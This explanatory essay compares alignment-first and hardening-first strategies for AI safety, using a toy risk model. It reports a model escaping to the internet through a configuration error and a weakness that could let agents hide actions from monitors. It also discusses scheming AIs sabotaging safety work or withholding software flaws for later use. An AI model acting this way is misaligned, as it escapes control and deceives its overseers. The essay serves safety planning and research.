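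Some people, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather stop AI development altogether. Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and to press on when they should back away. He still thinks Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to halt. Kokotajlo and his Plan A coauthors fear that a complete halt would be unstable and that few governments would accept it. Another proposal is to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. They worry that this would give a government with a hidden stock of chips a larger advantage, because nobody else would have many.

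Soares's objection is the hardest for supporters of alignment-first to answer. More time lets researchers run more experiments and recover from more mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee they will recognise the right answer. If the research done during a long pause is convincing slop, the same disaster could follow several years later.

### A partial pause

Cotra thinks a pause can be partial. People want a pause so that safety work and the rest of society can catch up with AI, and a company can achieve much of this by moving its AI labour from capability research to protective work.

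Suppose 80,000 of a company's 100,000 AI workers do capability research, the other 20,000 do safety research, and a dangerous successor is one year away. The company then moves 60,000 workers from capability research to safety. If the rate of progress is proportional to labour, the successor is now four years away, and the safety team can do 320,000 person-years of work before then, up from 20,000. If the rate follows the square root of labour, because extra workers add less and less, the successor is only two years away and the team can do 160,000 person-years. Even this less favourable case gives safety research eight times as much labour, because the team is four times larger and has twice as long to work.

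A rival that doesn't slow down could still end the window after one year. The safety team would then have done 80,000 person-years of work, four times as much as before, but the company would have lost its lead. Cotra's idea therefore works much better if several companies adopt it together.

Companies would also find a partial pause easier to evade than a complete one. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is running a large training job, but deciding what counts as safety research would be as hard as it would be under a binding safety share. Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule that would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This wouldn't guarantee any safety research, but inspectors could check it more easily.

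### Arguments against slowing

The usual argument against slowing down is that a less careful rival will overtake whoever slows first. Amodei estimates that the American lead is short, which would leave little room for a decade-long pause without China. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If much of China's progress comes from leaked American models and methods, the United States could lose very little of its lead by slowing down. Kokotajlo's argument is much weaker if Chinese companies can make the next advances themselves.

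Slowing down also delays benefits such as cures for diseases, and leaves people exposed for longer to pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander takes this seriously, because preventing new technology has usually turned out badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other dangers bring a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and that an aligned superintelligence would remove them. Waiting ten years would carry a 4.9% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.995^10). That would be worth accepting if the wait cut the risk from AI from 30% to 15%. Waiting 50 years would carry a chance of about 22%, which would be too high unless the extra 40 years made AI much safer still.

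Change under Plan A would still be fast by ordinary standards. Plan A projects that the economy will grow by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, though thezvi considers such projections too optimistic, if not crazy. Kokotajlo argues that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet has. If he is right, people would still get many of AI's benefits while they waited for superintelligence.

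Critics also warn that controls on computing power could lead to an authoritarian state. A government that decides who may use advanced chips can use that power against its opponents, and under Plan A two governments would jointly control the supply. But a race could also concentrate power by leaving one to three companies in charge of AIs that do most of the world's work. Requiring companies to publish their research would help against both dangers, since outsiders could see what the companies and governments were doing. A pause that kept the research secret would be much worse in this respect.

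### The pauses of 2026

The pauses so far have been much shorter than the one in Plan A. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September 2026. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted less than a month. In November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next model's main training for at least six weeks.

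OpenAI used some of its pause for a small version of what Cotra recommends. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the new flaws they found before resuming training. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, and OpenAI's report led to a public warning and updated versions. The agents' work improved both OpenAI's control over its models and the security of outside software, but a few weeks is too short for deeper alignment research.

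Amodei has called for an extra year or two, which would allow much more to be done but is far less time than Lifland wants. Both could be right, because an extra year could lower the risk a good deal and still leave it far too high.

So far the companies have also set the terms of their own pauses, and outsiders have had limited means of checking the results. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Rival governments would need much better evidence than this before agreeing to slow down together.

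## When each ordering gives the lower risk

A longer window gives early trustworthy AI more time to work, but somebody still has to decide how to divide that work between alignment and hardening. A small model can help show which facts favour each. All its inputs are invented, so its percentages are only useful for comparing plans.

Suppose a company has twelve months, and one month's work by its whole AI workforce counts as one unit. It spends *A* of its 12 units on alignment and *D* on hardening. The outcome depends on three chances:

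- *f* = 0.4 × exp(−*A*/6), the chance that the successor is misaligned;
- *h* = 0.8 × exp(−*D*/12), the chance that a misaligned successor causes a catastrophe;
- *x* = 0.1 × exp(−*D*/6), the chance of a catastrophe from exogenous risks.

With these formulas, six units of alignment work cut the chance of misalignment from 40% to about 15%, and six more cut it to about 5%. Hardening reduces exogenous risk at the same rate. It works half as fast against a misaligned successor, because the successor is a more capable attacker. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk is

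total risk = 1 − (1 − *f* × *h*) × (1 − *x*)

With no safety work, the total is 38.8%. Spending all 12 units on alignment lowers it to 13.9%, and spending them all on hardening lowers it to 13.0%. An even split gives 10.6%, almost exactly the lowest total any split can achieve.

The even split gives the lowest total risk because of the exogenous risk, *x*. If *x* is zero, all alignment gives 4.3%, the even split 7.1% and all hardening 11.8%. The total risk is then *f* × *h*, and a unit of alignment reduces *f* twice as fast as a unit of hardening reduces *h*, so moving a unit from alignment to hardening always raises the total risk.

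If exogenous risk is 10%, even perfect alignment work would leave a 10% chance of catastrophe. Hardening reduces both exogenous and misalignment risk, and the first few units remove more exogenous risk than the company adds in misalignment risk by doing less alignment work. Later units help less, so the company should stop hardening at some point. In this model, it should spend everything on alignment only if exogenous risk starts below about 2%, and everything on hardening only if it starts above about 46%. Between those levels, it should do some of both.

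### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others as above.

| Assumption | All alignment | Even split | All hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 13.9% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| No exogenous risk | 4.3% | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Many rivals (*x* starts at 33%) | 35.9% | 18.4% | 15.7% |
| Rivals adopt the project's alignment methods | 9.8% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
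| Misalignment is unlikely anyway (*f* starts at 5%) | 10.5% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Half the alignment work is useless | 20.6% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Half the hardening arrives too late | 13.9% | 14.7% | 22.4% |
| Defences don't work against the successor | 13.9% | 15.0% | 32.9% |

If 20 rivals each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for example, exogenous risk would start at 33%. A project that perfectly aligned its own successor would do little to reduce the risk from its rivals' AIs, so hardening would matter much more.

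This is one reason some people who worry about existential risk want very few actors to control powerful AI. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, told Wiblin in 2026 that this view isn't crazy but he disagrees with it. He thinks any single actor probably has mistaken moral views and would get less of the criticism that might correct them. He would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than one country, because the democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian. The model doesn't count a dictatorship as a catastrophe, so it makes plans that reduce the number of rivals look better than they should.

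Alignment work can also make rivals less dangerous. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, competitors would adopt a leading project's alignment solution if its deference tax were low enough, but those racing hard would refuse one with a high tax. The table's row for this case assumes that half of the exogenous risk comes from rivals' misaligned AIs, and that alignment work reduces that half as quickly as hardening does. Putting all the effort into alignment then does almost as well as splitting it evenly. If the deference tax stays high, rivals will probably ignore the methods, and the original row is more realistic.

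The choice depends on both how likely misalignment is and how much research reduces it. If misalignment is unlikely to begin with, alignment work has little left to fix and the company should mostly work on hardening. If misalignment is likely but research reduces it quickly, alignment work is very valuable. But research might barely reduce it. If six units of alignment work reduced *f* by only a tenth, putting all the work into alignment would give a total risk of about 33%. Putting it all into hardening would still give 13.0%, but only if hardening works against a misaligned successor, which is an assumption of the model. If it doesn't, both plans leave the risk at about a third, and the company would do better to delay the successor for as long as it can.

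Slop is one thing that could make half the alignment work useless, and in that case the all-hardening plan is the best of the three. Better checking favors aligning the next generation first. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers test for warning signs of misalignment and return to an earlier stage whenever they find serious ones. It hypothesizes that this process would probably produce a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that such a model would very likely be aligned, though Anthropic isn't certain of either.

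The second part depends on what share of misaligned models the tests catch. Suppose the company does six units of alignment work, so that about 15% of the successors it trains are misaligned, and it discards any that fail its tests. If the tests catch 80% of misaligned successors and never reject an aligned one, about 3% of those that pass are misaligned. To get the same reduction without tests, the company would need about nine more units of alignment work. If the tests catch only 20%, the misaligned share falls only to about 12%.

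A longer lead lets the company do more work before it has to build the successor. With a lead of four months instead of twelve, the best plan spends only about 0.4 units on hardening. With 24 months, it spends about 14 of its 24 units on hardening, because alignment work has removed most of the danger it can. This pattern fits Greenblatt and Larsen's advice that a company with a short lead should concentrate on alignment. The calculation keeps exogenous risk at 10% regardless of the window's length, though more outside dangers would probably arise in two years than in four months.

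The last two rows, in which hardening arrives late or fails against the successor, favour alignment. Even if hardening did nothing against the successor, the company should still spend about 2.5 units on it to reduce exogenous risk.

### Which work to do first

So far the model covers only how to divide the labour. The order also matters, because an aligned successor could do the remaining work much faster. This is the main reason for doing alignment first.

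Suppose the alignment-first project does six units of alignment work and builds the successor at month 6, before anyone has hardened the world. The successor is five times as productive as the AI that built it, so it does 30 units of hardening by month 12. The hardening-first project spends six months on hardening, then six on alignment, and builds its successor at month 12. Assume that any outside threat arrives at month 12.

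Alignment-first gives a total risk of 11.8% and hardening-first gives 10.6%. Under alignment-first, the hardening done by the successor almost eliminates exogenous risk, but it comes too late to protect the world from the successor. Nearly all of the 11.8% is the risk that the successor is misaligned and causes a catastrophe, so making the successor a hundred times as productive wouldn't help. A misaligned successor also might not do the hardening.

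Alignment-first gives the lower risk if alignment takes half as much work, which changes *A*/6 to *A*/3 in the formula for *f*. The total risk is then 4.4% for alignment-first and 6.2% for hardening-first, because building the successor early is less risky and the project still gets the extra hardening in return. The two orderings tie when the divisor is about 4.6. With a divisor of 3, the successor has to be only about 1.6 times as productive as its predecessor for alignment-first to give the lower risk.

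This test favors alignment-first because it ignores outside events before month 12. It also ends just before the hardening-first project's successor can do any work. The next table varies when the outside threat arrives and assumes each project's successor does 30 units of hardening in its first six months.

| Outside threat arrives | Alignment-first | Hardening-first | Alignment-first, cheap alignment | Hardening-first, cheap alignment |
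|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 20.6% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| Month 12 | 11.8% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Month 18 | 11.8% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 2.7% |

Alignment-first gives the lower risk at only one of the three dates, month 12, and only if alignment takes little work. At month 6, its successor hasn't had time to harden anything. By month 18, the hardening-first project has an equally productive successor, which it built in a safer world. In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt suggests that there might be a substantial delay between a handoff and the first external danger large enough to cause a catastrophe. Such a delay would give an early successor time to prepare, but it would also weaken the case for hurrying to build one.

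All of this assumes that the hardening-first project has a full year. If a rival that has done no alignment work builds its own successor at month 7, the hardening-first project has six units of defences and almost no alignment results, and the total risk is about 22%. The alignment-first project would already have its own successor, though only a month old, and its risk could stay near 12% if that successor could hold off the rival's. A short lead is probably the best reason to do alignment first, even if alignment requires quite a lot of work.

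A developer also has to keep some of its lead for the period after the handoff. According to Redwood Research's essay, people probably won't know how much lead the AIs will need, so they will have to guess how much to use before the handoff. The same uncertainty affects hardening first, because a developer that spends too long on defences may have to rush its alignment work.

Holden Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes how an early successor might help. He imagines an AI company with six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. He hopes cautious developers can release powerful, safe AIs before reckless ones have anything as good. People would use these AIs widely and give them more resources because they see them as safe. The AIs would then help build better ones, which would keep the cautious developers ahead. He also lists reasons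 this might fail, and thinks governments may then have to suppress dangerous AI projects by force.

Companies don't have to follow either order strictly. In a discussion of *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for a hypothetical developer, one commenter wanted each AI generation to spread through society as quickly as possible while the developer was still testing the next. People outside the company could then use the older model for hardening while the company worked on alignment. This might be better than following either order strictly, if the older model is safe to release and the company can spare the computing power.

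The model also assumes that defences never wear out and that there is only one successor, although small errors could grow over a chain of generations. It treats the two dangers as independent, but a reckless race could make both more likely. It counts every catastrophe as equally bad, so it shows no benefit from a backup system that reduces a disaster's death toll from billions to thousands. Most importantly, it assumes that the first AI really is trustworthy.

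### Assumptions that favour each ordering

The table shows which facts the model's inputs stand for. Alignment-first and hardening-first are rough tendencies here, in both which work gets more labour and which comes first.

| Assumption | Place in the model | Favours alignment-first | Favours hardening-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | The 0.4 and the 6 in *f* | Misalignment is likely, but research reduces it quickly | Misalignment is unlikely, or research hardly reduces it and defences still work |
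| Checking success | The share of alignment work that is sound | Tests catch most misaligned successors | Alignment results often look right and aren't, while people can test defences |
| Lead time | The 12 units | A few months | A year or more |
| Number of rivals | The 0.1 in *x* | Few, or willing to adopt the project's methods | Many and careless |
| Durability of defences | The 12 in *h* | The next generation soon gets past them | They still stop or slow the successor |
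| Production delays | The share of hardening that arrives in time | Factories and installation take longer than the window | The defences are mostly software, or stocks already exist |
| Successor's labour | The 30 units | It does far more work, before an outside threat arrives | It adds little, or the threat arrives first |

Nobody knows most of these facts well, and they may not all favor the same ordering. A company with a short lead and many careless rivals has a strong reason for each, and the leading companies seem to be roughly in that position now. The short lead favors aligning the next generation first, because there is too little time for much hardening. But the careless rivals favor hardening first, because even a perfectly aligned successor would face many dangerous AIs.

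*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends comparing whole plans and giving priority to those that need the fewest conditions to hold. Suppose alignment-first works only if the first AI is trustworthy, people can check its alignment work, and the lead lasts long enough. If each condition has an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 34%. Hardening-first might also need three conditions: a trustworthy first AI, defences that arrive in time, and defences that last.

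A project that did both would have two ways to succeed. If splitting the labour weakened neither, at least one would work 52% of the time. The figure would be 57% if the two were fully independent, but both need a trustworthy first AI. The essay also discusses a report that ranks a worldwide halt above other strategies, and interprets the ranking as favouring the strategy with the fewest conditions and several ways of succeeding. By that standard, a halt may be a better plan than either ordering if governments can agree on one.

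### If the first AI is not trustworthy

Choosing hardening doesn't avoid the problem of a scheming AI. Cotra argued to 80,000 Hours that such an AI would have reason to sabotage defence as well as alignment work. The roadmap likewise says developers need to control the AIs that work on cyber security and defensive technology, just as they need to control those that do safety research.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first AI secretly makes all its safety work worthless. In those cases the total risk is 38.8%, the same as with no safety work. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk is 18.9% if all the work goes to alignment, 18.1% if it all goes to hardening, and 16.2% if it is split evenly. Switching from the worst of these plans to the best lowers the risk by 2.7 percentage points. Under the even split, halving the chance that the first AI is untrustworthy lowers the risk by slightly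 more than that. So checking the first AI could easily matter as much as dividing its labour correctly.

Sabotage could make the work worse than useless, for example if an AI hid a backdoor in the successor or in the power grid's software. Slop may do less harm, but if it ruined half of the alignment work and half of the hardening, all three plans would have a risk of between 20% and 23%, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

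Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she is fairly optimistic about using control techniques to get useful work out of early AIs, even ones that may be misaligned. In the bad case she describes, the techniques fail and the AIs help only to make AI more capable, while holding back on alignment, biodefence and everything else that would protect people. She hopes that companies would have to disclose such a failure and that governments would slow AI down in response. People would then have more time, but they would have to do the protective work themselves.

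MacAskill suggests that companies pay misaligned AIs to prove they are misaligned, or to do safety work they would otherwise refuse to do properly. The price depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the world economy, which MacAskill roughly values at a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it would need at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. An AI that strongly prefers a sure thing might accept far less. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse.

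Paying the AI might work for either ordering, but a company can't easily make a binding promise to pay, and the AI may suspect that the offer is another test. Payment also doesn't help people recognise good safety work, so a scheming AI could take the money and still deliver something subtly flawed.

### Whether defences are easier to check

Bad defensive work is in some ways easier to catch than bad alignment work, so people could give the more doubtful AIs defensive tasks. An engineer can run the original attack against a patched program and see whether it still works. A laboratory can measure how many particles get through a mask, and a vaccine has to pass trials. The equivalent test for alignment would be to give the successor real power without restrictions, which people can't safely do.

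But these tests only catch bad work that an AI hands over. Suppose an AI finds 100 serious flaws in a power grid's software and reports 95 of them. Engineers confirm that all 95 are real and that the patches work, so the AI looks excellent. It could still use the five flaws it withheld to break in later. To rule this out, the engineers would have to show that no flaws remain, which is much harder than checking the reported ones. Formal verification can do this for a few small programs, but only if people write the right specification.

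A second AI could search the same code. Ideally it would come from another developer, because a copy of the first might withhold the same flaws. If two AIs search independently and each finds 80 flaws, with 64 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 80 × 80 / 64, or 100. Together they have found 96, so about four probably remain undiscovered. This estimate fails if both AIs tend to miss the same kinds of flaw or if they are working together. Even so, nobody currently has a comparable way to estimate how many undiscovered faults remain in a successor's alignment.

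A mistake in hardening is also likely to do less damage than a mistake in alignment, because a bad patch usually leaves one program exposed, while a bad alignment method could affect every copy of the successor. This advantage is smaller if the same AI writes patches for thousands of organisations, because it could put a similar weakness in all of them.

Defences against the successor are harder to check than defences against people. Testing whether a network can keep out the next generation of AI requires an attacker as capable as that generation, which nobody has until the successor exists. Engineers can extrapolate from weaker attackers, but a network that always kept out one AI may fail against the next. In the model's terms, people can fairly reliably check the work that lowers *x*, but the work that lowers *h* may be about as hard to check as alignment.

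This suggests giving an AI of uncertain loyalty tasks whose results can be fully tested, such as measuring mask materials or proving properties of small programs. It also counts against putting that AI in sole charge of security at the company that built it. The roadmap calls AI work on security infrastructure "scary", because an AI that builds a company's defences must either be controlled itself or be too weak to be a plausible schemer.

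### What a leading developer should do

A leading developer, a government and a philanthropic foundation may need to divide their efforts between alignment and hardening differently. The right split for each depends on what it can influence and what the others are already doing.

Suppose a developer puts all 12 of its units of labour into alignment, and an outside organisation has another 6. If the outsider also works on alignment, the total risk falls from 13.9% to 11.4%. If it works on hardening, the total risk falls to 6.2%. So even an outsider that would choose alignment-first for the whole world might reduce risk more by putting all its own labour into hardening.

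The developer has a clear advantage in alignment because it can examine the successor's internal activity, change its training, run expensive tests and refuse to release it. Outsiders can't do any of this without the developer's permission. The developer also decides when to build the successor, so it has the most control over the order of the work and the length of the window. It can also do some hardening at little expense, such as giving defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws.

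Karnofsky would give such a company three jobs besides alignment: keeping its models secure, making deals with rivals, and producing things that benefit everyone, such as safety methods. Deals could include sharing information, giving rivals a financial stake in the leading company, or even merging. If rivals gain when the leader succeeds, they have less reason to race. These deals reduce exogenous risk without using much AI labour, though a merger would also concentrate power.

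Cotra mentions two uses of AI labour that might appeal to a company more than protective work. One is building up enough power to challenge governments, which she calls "very evil". The other is making products that people want to buy, and people don't spend much on biodefence. A company that decides for itself how much AI labour to devote to safety will face both temptations.

A developer may also be a poor judge of whether the world needs the next AI generation quickly. Karnofsky accepts that a cautious company might, as a last resort, have to deploy an AI it isn't sure is safe because others are about to deploy something worse. But he wants a high bar for this, since each company may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. The same bias can affect the choice between orderings. A company that wants to build the next generation anyway can easily persuade itself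 that alignment will take little effort and the outside threat is close, which are the conditions that favour building early.

The roadmap mentions that the leading company could avoid the race altogether by no longer making its AIs more capable, putting all its resources into safety, and letting a rival overtake it. It would then offer its results to whoever built the successor. According to the roadmap, company leaders are unlikely to agree to this, and the rival might ignore the results. Still, it would make sense if the company's alignment methods were cheap enough for rivals to adopt, and the decision might convince governments that the danger was real.

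### What a government should do

Most governments can't train or inspect a frontier model themselves, and they adopt AI more slowly than companies. A government that waits for the window to open and then buys AI labour for alignment research would probably achieve little. Governments have much more power over the other inputs. They can order masks, replace old computer systems and require suppliers to screen DNA orders. They can also lengthen the window or reduce the number of rivals who could cause a catastrophe.

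These powers could change which ordering a developer should follow. If governments cut the starting exogenous risk from 10% to 2%, for example by making rivals accept inspections, a developer could spend all its labour on alignment with a total risk of about 6%. If they lengthened the window from one year to two, the developer could finish more of its alignment work and then do a good deal of hardening. Greenblatt orders his Plans A to E by the political will each requires. Plans with less political will leave less time for safety work, and Plan A allows ten years.

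Governments can also permit cooperation that companies can't safely arrange by themselves. Wiblin suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that rival companies could sign a contract to use half their computing power for safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra expected such a contract to raise antitrust problems. A government could make an exception, though somebody would still have to decide what counted as safety research.

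Some of the necessary work suits a neutral organisation better than a company or a single government. Karnofsky imagines a body that tracks the most advanced AI projects, spreads good safety practices, and acts against dangerous projects. It might be a private nonprofit or an international agency backed by a treaty. He thinks its influence would come mainly from the quality of its advice, which governments would normally follow.

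Such a body would also have to decide who could see dangerous information. A description of how to avoid misalignment may reveal how to build more powerful AI, so Karnofsky would sometimes share it with cautious developers but not with everyone. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is another research agenda that includes work for public institutions. Its chapter on societal resilience covers monitoring of the AI ecosystem, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

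### What a philanthropic funder should do

A foundation usually has neither a government's legal powers nor a developer's access to the newest models. Even if it owns chips, it needs a deal with a developer to run those models on them. It could lose that access if one developer pulls far ahead and keeps its best model secret, though Cotra thinks investors who want short-term profits would make secrecy harder.

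This favours hardening that doesn't depend on the newest model. A foundation can pay for stockpiles and clean-air equipment years before the window opens, and they will still be useful if companies later stop selling their best AIs. It also favours spending on AI labour early in the window, while good models are still on sale. If the foundation wants to fund alignment research, it can choose problems that don't need access to a company's successor model. For example, Cotra suggests that a funder might support more mathematical safety research if AI turns out to be especially good at mathematics.

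Large foundations also have to change how they work. When Cotra spoke to Wiblin in 2025, more than 80% of the grant money at her former foundation paid salaries. A junior employee typically found a grant and persuaded a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. That process doesn't suit spending a billion dollars on AI labour within a few weeks, because nobody would leave such a decision to a junior employee.

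Cotra worries particularly about AI becoming excellent at safety research or manufacturing while staying bad at the foundation's own work. The staff would still be making grants by hand and wouldn't feel that anything had changed, even when it was time to spend heavily on AI labour. She suggests that the foundation regularly test how much of its grantees' work AI can do, and track its spending on AI separately from its other grants. It could then increase that spending gradually instead of making one enormous decision with hardly any time left.
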